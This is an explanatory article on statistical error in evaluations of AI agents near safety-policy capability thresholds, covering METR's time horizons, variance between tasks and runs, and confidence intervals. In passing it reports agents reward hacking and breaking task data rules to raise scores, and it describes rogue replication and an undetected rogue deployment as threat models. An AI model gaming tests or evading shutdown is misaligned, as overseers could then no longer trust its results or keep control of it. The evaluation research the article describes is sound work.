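# Run-to-run variance and wide error bars when AI agents are tested near capability thresholds

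## The measurements and the decisions they feed

AI developers and outside evaluators test new language models for abilities that could make them dangerous without stronger safeguards. Many of these tests involve agents, each consisting of a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a command line, and the software that runs the loop. Evaluators give the agent a set of tasks, record how often it succeeds and infer what it could do elsewhere. This inference is uncertain because the same agent can finish a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and because the tasks are a small sample of those the evaluators might have written. The uncertainty matters most when a model's measured ability is close to a level at which its developer has committed to act.

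METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, runs the best-known tests of this kind and publishes much of its data, so its procedure is a convenient example.

### One test from start to finish

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe a METR task as written instructions, a field for the solution and a scorer, which is a function that marks the result as a success or failure. In one METR task, the agent has to recover the performance a small language model lost when its embeddings were shuffled. Embeddings are a table with a row of numbers for each word or word fragment, so shuffling the rows gives the model another word's numbers for every word. METR counts this task among its day-long ones.

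METR first pays software engineers to attempt each task with the same instructions as the agents, and times them. It typically collects about four attempts per task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less distorted by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. METR calls this the task's length and uses it to measure difficulty. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

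The model then needs a scaffold, the software that supplies its tools, prompts and memory. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how evaluators try the model on a small development set, pick a scaffold that suits it and fix failures unrelated to ability. The choice of scaffold can change the result a good deal, so a score reflects the model and the scaffold together. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, a preliminary comparison suggested that the model did much worse with Codex, OpenAI's own coding scaffold, than with METR's.

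A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, from the start of the task to its scoring. The agent reads the instructions, then repeatedly issues commands and reads their output until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per run, its largest budget up to then, and found only a modest benefit beyond 5 million. When agents complete a task, they usually do so several times faster than people, but a run can still last hours if the task takes a person days.

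METR runs the agent six independent times on each task, for roughly 1,000 runs in all. These could in theory finish in about a day, but the evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need fixing, and people have to check the automatic scores. They look in particular for reward hacks, runs in which the agent passed by cheating. Keyword searches and language models flag suspicious runs, several human reviewers examine them, and METR re-scores clear cases of cheating as failures.

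Testing produces a table of successes and failures, which evaluators reduce to a single number. They call the set of tasks a task suite and treat it as a sample from a larger population of tasks. The simplest summary is the average success rate. METR's headline figure is the 50% time horizon, which is the task length, measured in human expert working time, at which a curve fitted to the results gives the agent a 50% chance of success. The 50% time horizon of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, is about four minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a suite of 228 tasks, put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes.

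### The two capabilities at issue

A capability threshold is a level of ability that, under a developer's safety policy, calls for stronger safeguards or further review. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" has two conditions, as summarised in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the work, and the cause must plausibly be the automation of AI research rather than, say, faster growth in computing power. In an amended securities filing of November 10, 2026, Anthropic said that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

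METR defines the same danger as AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold compared with researchers who have no AI assistance, or that otherwise sets off a rapid "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI improves AI.

Twofold and tenfold look far apart, but the first describes the pace of capabilities and the second the pace of researchers. Cotra connects the two with some rough arithmetic:

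- Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the total to double its pace.
- Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the rate of discovery goes as the square root of labour times the square root of experimental compute, then labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times.
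- Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. After several months at the faster pace, the speed-up needed to hold it may be around ten times.

Cotra calls the last figure very uncertain. If it is about right, Anthropic's criterion and METR's fall in nearly the same place.

The shuffled-embeddings problem is a fair example of a task that bears on AI research. It is technical, self-contained and easy for a program to score. Research also requires judgment, which METR has begun to test. In one newer task, models designed evaluations of AI for METR's researchers to grade. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review.

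The other capability is autonomous replication, which METR calls rogue replication. An agent has it if it can acquire and maintain the resources it needs to operate independently of humans, and can keep people from shutting those resources down. The agent would have to get money and computers despite police and fraud-prevention teams, so METR expects this to require much more reliability than a coding test does. METR's examples of software tasks that would take an expert more than 20 hours include setting up a language model to keep answering requests when hardware fails. An agent trying to keep copies of itself running would face much the same problem. A lesser form of independence may already be within reach. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents in use inside AI companies could plausibly have launched a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents keeps working on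 its own without any person knowing, and plausibly had a motive to do so.

Neither definition contains a score, so an evaluator has to judge what test result would correspond to each threshold. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, METR argued that a 50% time horizon of up to 20 hours would still be too short for either danger, partly because agents do better on tidy benchmark tasks than in real settings. For example, earlier agents had solved many hour-long coding problems but made catastrophic errors when asked to stock a vending machine.

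### What a confidence interval can settle

Suppose an agent tries 20 different tasks once each and solves 12, for an observed success rate of 60%. The standard error, a measure of how far an observed rate typically falls from the true one, is about √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or 11 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, here from 39% to 81%. Quadrupling the number of tasks to 80, with the same success rate, would halve the interval's width, giving a range of 49% to 71%.

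The 95% means that if evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh tasks, about 95 in every 100 of their intervals would contain the true rate. This is different from a 95% chance that the true rate lies between 39% and 81%, which would also depend on what one believed about the agent before the test. METR's intervals for the time horizon similarly indicate how far the estimate might move with a new set of tasks.

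An interval can lie entirely below a threshold, entirely above it, or across it. With a threshold of four hours, three published results provide one example of each. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports the figures for OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports those for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The second threshold in the table, 20 hours, is the level that METR had still considered too low for concern. No developer uses either figure as its official threshold.

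| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Line at 4 hours | Line at 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | below | below |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | across | below |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | above | across |

The classification is uncertain only when the interval crosses the threshold, so a wide interval is not a problem if the threshold is far away. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans more than 60 hours but still places the model clearly above the four-hour threshold.

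Evaluators rule a capability out by showing that a model falls short of the threshold even at the upper end of the plausible range, and rule it in by showing that the model exceeds the threshold even at the lower end. METR tried to rule out dangerous capabilities when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. To assess whether further development over the next six months might be dangerous, METR also projected the trend forward on aggressive assumptions, which gave an upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. That was under 20 hours, and METR concluded that the risk was low unless the trend broke.

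The interval covers only sampling error. A poor scaffold or a faulty task makes an agent look weaker than it is, and extra runs don't remove this bias. METR therefore recalculated the result under other assumptions. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting reward hacks as successes raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. Both figures are well within the original interval, so sampling error was a much larger problem in this case. METR could not check everything itself and relied, for instance, on OpenAI's assurance that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities.

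A false negative means classing a model as below a threshold when it is above, and a false positive is the reverse. When the interval crosses the threshold, either classification could be wrong. Leaving the model unclassified amounts to treating it as below the threshold if its developer carries on as before.

The harm from missing a capability may compound over time. An agent that can avoid shutdown and gather resources might hold more of them each month, and automated research might produce models that automate research further. A false alarm causes delay and unneeded safeguards until a better test corrects it. Compounding is an assumption. Cotra treats it as the reasonable default, though Cotra's own arithmetic also includes a growing scarcity of easy ideas, which works against it.

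Ruling out a capability became harder during 2026, because the strongest models reached the top of the task suite that METR used to measure the time horizon. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Evaluators call a suite saturated when a model solves most of the hardest tasks and fails too few to show where its ability ends. Cotra attributes the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6, 66 hours, to near-saturation. In March, METR (2026) reported that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

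METR's update of November 20 added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Even with the longer tasks, the measurements are still less clear than they used to be. In the full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

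## How tasks and repeated runs each add error

When an agent solves 12 of 20 tasks, the 11-point standard error on its success rate reflects chance in both which tasks the evaluators wrote and how each run went. Runs at the same task differ because a language model picks each token partly at random and the tools it calls do not always respond the same way. Writing more tasks reduces the error from both sources, while repeating runs reduces only the error from variation within each task.

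### The variance of an average score

Suppose evaluators draw N tasks independently from a large population and run the agent m times on each. The agent's true success rate on each task, p, is the share of runs that would succeed if it repeated the task indefinitely. The suite's score is the average share of successful runs across the N tasks.

On a single task, a run counts as 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so its variance is p(1 − p). This is largest when p is one half, and zero when the agent always or never succeeds. Averaging m independent runs divides it by m. But p varies too, because the evaluators could have drawn a different task. By the law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory, the variance of one task's score is the variance of p across tasks plus the average of p(1 − p)/m. Averaging over N independent tasks divides the whole sum by N:

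Variance of the suite's score = Var(p)/N + E[p(1 − p)]/(N·m)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same formula for language-model tests in general.

Var(p) is the between-task variance, the spread in the agent's true success rate from one task to another. E[p(1 − p)] is the run-to-run variance, the spread in results when the agent repeats the same task, averaged over tasks. The number of runs, m, divides only the run-to-run variance, so more runs cannot bring the standard error below √(Var(p)/N).

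With one run per task, the formula reduces to the one behind the 11-point figure. If P is the average success rate, then Var(p) equals E[p²] − P² and E[p(1 − p)] equals P − E[p²]. Adding them cancels the E[p²] terms and leaves P(1 − P), which depends only on the score. An evaluator who runs each task once can therefore calculate the right standard error without knowing how much of it comes from the tasks and how much from the runs. The evaluator needs to know the split when deciding whether to run the tasks again.

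### An agent that always solves a third of its tasks

METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's time horizon, the GPT-5 agent succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks. It failed on every run for another third and succeeded on only some runs for the rest.

In a simplified case, an agent always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third and solves each of the rest half the time. Its average success rate is 50%. If p is the agent's success rate on a task, two-thirds of the tasks have a p that is 0.5 away from the average, so Var(p) is 2/3 × 0.25, or 1/6. Only the remaining third has any run-to-run variance, so E[p(1 − p)] is 1/3 × 0.25, or 1/12. Differences between tasks therefore account for two-thirds of the total variance.

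The table shows this agent's standard error in percentage points, starting with 31 tasks, which is how many tasks in METR's January 2026 suite take a person eight hours or more. The last column excludes the variance between tasks.

| Runs per task | 31 tasks | 124 tasks | 31 tasks, run-to-run variance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 7.6 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Unlimited | 7.3 | 3.7 | 0 |

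Going from one run per task to six removes 1.4 points of error, and unlimited further runs would remove only another 0.3. Quadrupling the number of tasks from 31 to 124, with one run each, halves the error and takes fewer runs in total (124) than running 31 tasks six times each (186).

Real tasks are less neatly divided than the example's three equal groups. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time has a 53% chance of succeeding in all six runs, so GPT-5 probably has a success rate below 100% on some of the tasks it solved every time. Changing the example's success rates from 100%, 50% and 0% to 90%, 50% and 10% would lower the standard error for 31 tasks and six runs from 7.6 points to 6.5.

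The variance splits differently for other agents and tasks. Miller works through a case in which success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average is again 50%, but the two components swap sizes, with 1/12 between tasks and 1/6 from run to run. With 31 tasks, going from one run per task to six would then cut the standard error from 9.0 points to 6.0, so repetition would help much more.

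A single score can't distinguish these cases. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a real example from two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid. The language models tested averaged about 83% on both sets. On the table problems, their results were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same problem but varied more from one problem to the next.

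### Dividing a budget between tasks and runs

If evaluators have a fixed total number of runs, B, then N·m equals B and the run-to-run part of the variance is E[p(1 − p)]/B however they divide the runs. Only Var(p)/N depends on the division, and it is smallest when they use as many tasks as possible. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) make this argument for agents in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. They calculate that, with 400 runs and a between-task variance five times the run-to-run variance, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. The one-third agent's standard error falls almost as much, from 13.0 points to 4.3. On GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, Mustahsan and colleagues measured between-task shares of variance from 30% to 77%, so the one-third agent's 67% is not unusual.

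This argument assumes that new tasks are free, but METR (2026) describes building tasks and timing people on them as "super expensive". When tasks cost money, the best number of runs per task is the square root of the product of two ratios: the cost of a new task divided by the cost of a run, and the run-to-run variance divided by the between-task variance. For the one-third agent, the variance ratio is one half, so six runs per task would be best if a new task cost 72 times as much as a run. Evaluators can reuse a task on many models, which lowers its effective cost and favours writing more tasks.

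An evaluator with 186 results from repeated runs of 31 tasks might mistakenly pool them as 186 independent observations and calculate a standard error of √(0.25/186), or 3.7 points, when the true standard error is 7.6. Miller warns against this because several attempts at one task are not independent draws from the population of tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues give the pooled formula for confidence intervals, although they reject pooling elsewhere in the same paper. The evaluator can instead average the runs within each task, take the standard deviation of the 31 averages and divide it by √31. The result includes the error from both tasks and repeated runs, so the evaluator doesn't have to estimate them separately.

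Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens, to remove run-to-run variance. Suppose a temperature of zero made the one-third agent fully repeatable. It would then either always or never solve each task it used to solve half the time. The run-to-run variance would disappear, but if those tasks split evenly, Var(p) would rise from 1/6 to 1/4. The standard error for 31 tasks would then be 9.0 points no matter how many times the evaluators repeated them. They would also be measuring a different agent from the one people use.

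### A fixed suite or a wider capability

Between-task variance matters only if the tasks are meant to represent a larger set of tasks. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, how well a model does on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, how well it would do across the larger population of similar questions. Each needs its own confidence interval.

Suppose the one-third agent scores 50% on 31 tasks with six runs each. If we treat the suite as fixed, only run-to-run variance counts, so the standard error is 2.1 points and the 95% interval runs from 46% to 54%. If we treat the suite as a sample, the standard error is 7.6 points and the interval runs from 35% to 65%. If a safety policy set its threshold at 60%, only the narrower interval would rule the capability out.

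The narrow interval is sometimes the right one. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the examples of a driving-theory test whose questions are published in advance and a set of important open problems that people want solved for their own sake. Most tests are meant to reveal an underlying ability, and for those Wang considers it an error to report only run-to-run variance. Wang finds this error in the confidence intervals published by the makers of Terminal-Bench, a suite of fewer than 100 command-line tasks.

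Threshold decisions concern capabilities wider than solving METR's 31 longest tasks, such as whether a model could do the work of an AI researcher or keep itself running. Both would involve problems that no evaluator has written down. The error estimate therefore has to include between-task variance, which may be the largest part of the error in practice. METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty in its time horizons, often amounting to a factor of two in either direction. Its suite has about 230 tasks to cover everything from one second to more than 20 hours of human work, so the result depends heavily on which kinds of task are common at a given length.

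Evaluators do not draw tasks at random from any population, and METR concedes that the distribution behind its suite is not well defined. It mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two, and it needs tasks that a program can score. These choices could make the suite easier or harder than real research, and the variance formula doesn't account for such a bias. Going back to the narrow interval would still be wrong, because even a random sample of 31 tasks would leave the one-third agent with an error of at least 7.3 points, and any mismatch between the suite and real work would add to that error. More runs don't correct the mismatch. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that they can narrow the uncertainty around the wrong population.

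Subtracting two agents' scores on the same tasks cancels much of the between-task variance, because a hard task tends to lower both scores. For example, METR estimated o3's time horizon on the same set of tasks with its old and new testing software, and got 94 minutes (interval 49 to 171) with the old and 78 minutes (39 to 150) with the new. The intervals overlap almost completely, but when METR compared the scores task by task, it found that o3 had done significantly better with the old software.

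When two models are compared on the same tasks, the shared difficulty of the tasks cancels, and most of the remaining error usually comes from the runs. Wang found this pattern across many tests. Repeated runs are therefore far more useful for comparisons than for threshold decisions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models would have to differ by about 11 points for an ordinary comparison to detect it. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4. A developer could use this method to show that a new model is hardly better than an old one, but would still need to know how far the old model was from the threshold, and that estimate is subject to the full between-task variance.

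### Intervals from small samples

The variance formula holds for any number of tasks, but the usual 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors to either side also assumes that the average score follows a normal distribution. That is a good approximation for thousands of tasks but a poor one for a few dozen, especially when the agent solves nearly all of them or nearly none.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulations to test how often 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) contain the true success rate. They chose 100 true rates at random and generated 200 sets of results from each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from recomputing the score on resampled data, also fell short.

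Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. The Wilson interval contains every true rate that would make the observed score unsurprising, and it uses the variance implied by each of those rates instead of the variance implied by the score. These are the two kinds of interval for an agent that tries 31 independent tasks once each:

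| Tasks solved | Normal approximation | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 11% |
| 1 | −3% to 9% | 1% to 16% |
| 15 | 31% to 66% | 32% to 65% |

The methods agree closely for an agent that solves about half the tasks. For an agent that solves only one, the normal approximation gives an interval that includes impossible negative rates and has an upper end of 9% when it should be about 16%. Underestimating the upper end is dangerous because evaluators rely on it to rule out a capability. If the agent solves no tasks, the normal interval has zero width, which suggests complete certainty.

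### Tasks from the same family

Everything so far assumes that tasks are independent. METR's roughly 230 tasks come from about 80 families of one to 20 somewhat similar tasks. An agent that can do one task in a family can probably do the others, so another task from the same family adds less information than one from a different family.

In the extreme case, the tasks in a family are so alike that the agent has the same success rate on all of them. If the one-third agent runs once on each of 124 tasks, grouped into 31 such families of four, its standard error is 7.8 points, compared with 4.5 if the tasks were independent. Running 31 tasks four times each would give the same 7.8 points, because a near-copy of a task is in effect another run of the original. If the success rates within a family had a correlation of 0.5 instead, the standard error would be about 6.4 points.

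Miller measured the effect on real tests with clustered standard errors, which add a term for how similarly the model scores on questions from the same group. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, or about 16 per passage. Its standard error was 1.34 points with clustering and 0.44 without, a ratio of 3.05, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. The correction was smaller on tests with smaller groups. The ratio was 1.88 for a set of mathematics problems with ten translations of each, and 1.10 for another reading test with about three questions per passage.

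METR reduces the influence of large families by weighting each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts four times as much as a family with one task, instead of 16 times. METR also resamples whole families when it calculates its confidence intervals. Even with standard errors corrected for clustering, confidence intervals in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues missed the true value too often when samples were small. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group did well at every sample size.

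### What zero successes can rule out

An agent that fails every run may still have the capability being tested. If its true success rate is p, the chance that it fails n independent runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the highest success rate that remains plausible at the 95% level. For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 31 failures, 3/n gives 9.7% and the exact formula gives 9.2%. After six failures, 3/n gives 50% and the exact formula gives 39%, so the exact formula is better for very small samples.

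The same rule limits how much reliability a perfect score can prove. If an agent succeeds in all of n independent runs, it may still fail at a rate of about 3/n, so showing a 99% success rate takes about 300 consecutive successes. This agrees with METR's estimate that measuring a 99% time horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks at each length. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's estimated 99% time horizon would be zero.

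The n in the rule must count independent observations. Suppose an agent fails all six runs on each of 31 tasks. Dividing 3 by 186 to conclude that its success rate is below 1.6% would be wrong, because the agent might reliably solve 5% of the tasks in the population and fail the rest. A random sample of 31 tasks would then miss every task it can solve about 20% of the time, however often the evaluators repeated the runs.

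## What experiments with repeated runs have found

Evaluators often run an agent once on each task and report the share of tasks it solved. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much this score depends on luck by running each agent configuration ten times on every task in SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark has 500 bug reports and feature requests from real software projects, and the agent has to change the code so that automated tests pass. The study used three open-weight models, each in two scaffolds. Each of these six agents ran at its model's usual temperature and at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. The 12 configurations came to 60,000 runs.

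The table gives the average score over ten repeats, in percent, and the standard deviation from one repeat to the next.

| Model | Scaffold | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
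| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. A single run of DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent could have scored anywhere from 28.8% to 32.4%.

Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread for any agent. A standard deviation from ten runs can easily be off by a quarter, so the apparent increases in spread may be due to chance. But the setting lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other, so an evaluator who chose it for repeatability would have badly underestimated that model. The choice of scaffold had an even larger effect on Devstral-2, which solved 64% of the tasks in one and 35% in the other.

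The run-to-run spreads are small partly because the suite is large. By the variance formula, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks would be about 6 points on 31 tasks. The formula also implies that two runs at the same task ended differently on about 22% of tasks for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym and about 12% for Devstral-2 in nano-agent.

### Why identical runs diverge

A model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then uses those probabilities to draw the next token at random. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces how one draw affects the rest of a run. The chosen token becomes part of the text the model reads, so it changes the probabilities of every later token. If this leads the agent to issue a different command, the agent gets different output back and continues from there.

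Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their length. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the first difference came at a median of token 5 at the usual temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a problem in the web framework Django. Then one run went on to "search for" a piece of code and the other to "check" the source. The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task. Most pairs of runs still end with the same result despite diverging early.

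At temperature 0 there is no random draw, but the arithmetic can still vary. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, quoted in Willison (2025), consider this varying load the main reason hosted models give different answers to the same prompt.

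Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect by running models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 points across the 12 set-ups. The spread disappeared when the researchers used 32-bit numbers instead of a common 16-bit format. In one example, the model's most probable next word was "know" on one set-up, at 50% against 44% for "have", but on another set-up "have" led by a hundredth of a percentage point. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), numerical noise significantly affects tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, but has almost no effect on those with probabilities close to 0 or 1.

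Software that always adds numbers in the same order removes this variation, but outside evaluators who use a developer's hosted model usually cannot install it.

Tools and networks add further variation. A web page may change between runs, or a database may respond too late. Mustahsan and colleagues stopped any query that ran past 120 seconds and counted it as wrong, so a slow server could turn a correct answer into a failure. Variation can be much lower in a controlled environment. *ContractBench* (2026) describes a suite of 33 tasks run at temperature 0 with a simulated clock. Eight tasks in which timing matters, such as using a download link before it expires, accounted for most of the run-to-run variance. On the other 25, three repeats nearly always gave the same result.

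The scorer can be inconsistent too. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports tests of agents that use tools and images. Repeating the whole test three times gave standard deviations of 1.2 points for one model and 0.7 for another. When a language model acting as judge scored the same recorded runs three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79 points. Three repeats are too few for a precise comparison, but the judge seems to have been about as inconsistent as the agents.

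### Consistency on individual tasks

The score of a whole suite averages out much of what happens on each task. Mustahsan and colleagues propose reporting the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) alongside it, a measure that psychologists and medical researchers use to check whether repeated measurements agree. It is the between-task share of the total variance:

ICC = Var(p) / (Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)])

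The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 1 if the agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the others, and 0 if it has the same chance of success on every task. The ICC is also the correlation between the results of two runs at the same task. The one-third agent from the worked examples has an ICC of 0.67.

Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times on each question in GAIA and on 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents. They call an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of at least 0.75 good and one below 0.5 poor. On the 26 hardest GAIA questions, GPT-4o with web search scored 6.6% with an ICC of 0.30, and GPT-5 with web search scored 44.2% with an ICC of 0.63. They conclude that GPT-5 was more consistent as well as more accurate.

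GPT-5 had the higher ICC on these 26 questions but also the larger run-to-run error. This is possible because the ICC is a share of the total variance, which differed greatly between the two models. GPT-4o failed almost every question, which left little room for variation. Its run-to-run variance works out at about 0.04, against 0.09 for GPT-5, so one pass through the questions would have a run-to-run standard error of 4 points for GPT-4o and 6 points for GPT-5. On the easiest GAIA questions, however, GPT-5 had both the higher ICC and the lower run-to-run variance. Evaluators therefore need to report the run-to-run variance itself.

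Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend 8 to 16 runs per question for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex ones, because their ICC estimates kept falling up to those numbers of runs. Most of the fall comes from their formula. The average of two runs still contains half the run-to-run variance, which the formula counts as variance between tasks. For GPT-5 on the easiest questions, this bias alone would produce the observed fall from 0.80 with two runs to 0.77 with 64. Subtracting the leftover variance would remove the bias, although an estimate from two runs would still be imprecise.

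In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) tested six agents (three scaffolds, each paired with two models) on a single machine-learning task, running each agent 52 times under the same settings. In each run, the agent started with a working program that predicts which US flights will leave at least 15 minutes late, and could run up to 40 experiments to improve it. The score is the probability that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights that the agent never saw.

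The starting program scored 0.715, and the six agents raised this to between 0.736 and 0.746 on average. A typical agent's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107 across runs, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst agents' averages. Retraining a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002, so nearly all the spread came from differences in what the agents did, including any caused by changes in the hosted models behind them.

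Because the score is continuous, it also shows how a pass mark can create or hide inconsistency. Across the six agents, the middle 90% of runs that followed the rules scored between 0.722 and 0.759. About 95% of those runs would pass with a mark of 0.722, about half with a mark of 0.741, and about 5% with a mark of 0.759. The agents' behaviour is identical in all three cases, but the run-to-run variance of the pass-or-fail result is about five times as large with the 0.741 mark as with either of the others.

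Ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the task's rules on data, for example by training on a file meant only for evaluation. Excluding them lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770 but hardly changed the differences between the agents' averages. An evaluator interested in an agent's best run therefore has to check for violations first, and will find more violations as the number of repeats grows.

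### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two agents differ by Δ points on a fixed suite, and each one's score has a standard deviation of σ from one repeat of the suite to the next. The number of repeats needed for each agent is about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many repeats are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (z = 0.84), while limiting the chance of finding one where there is none to 5% (z = 1.96). At the median run-to-run standard deviation in their experiment, 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine repeats per agent and a 1-point gain about 36. Detecting a 1-point gain would take eight repeats for the agent whose scores varied least and 51 for the one whose scores varied most. Each repeat covers all 500 tasks, so comparing two agents to detect a 2-point gain takes about 9,000 runs.

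Comparing an agent with a fixed score takes half as many repeats of that agent as comparing it with another agent, because the fixed score has no error. This would be relevant to a safety policy whose threshold is a score on a particular test suite.

In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) did similar calculations for methods that improve an agent automatically. These methods rewrite the agent's prompts, notes or scaffold, test the new version and keep changes that raise the score. In nine papers that introduced such methods, the median lead over the strongest competitor was 3.4 points, and the middle half of the leads ranged from 1.2 to 6.6. The table shows how many runs of each method would be needed to detect leads of these sizes.

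| Suite | 1.2 points | 3.4 points | 6.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 33 | 5 | 2 |
| OfficeQA | 75 | 10 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | 152 | 19 | 6 |
| Terminal-Bench | 181 | 23 | 6 |

Each run in this table produces a new version of the agent from scratch and tests it once, so the numbers also reflect differences between versions produced by the same method, which don't affect an evaluator testing one finished agent. On Terminal-Bench, most of the variance came from the testing itself, and testing each version many times would cut the 23 runs to three. The standard deviation between tests of the same version was typically 3.5 to 4 points, and it was no smaller for the stronger models. Zeng and colleagues used only 53 Terminal-Bench tasks. The 1.5 points that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on 500 tasks would be 4.6 points on 53, so the two experiments agree fairly well.

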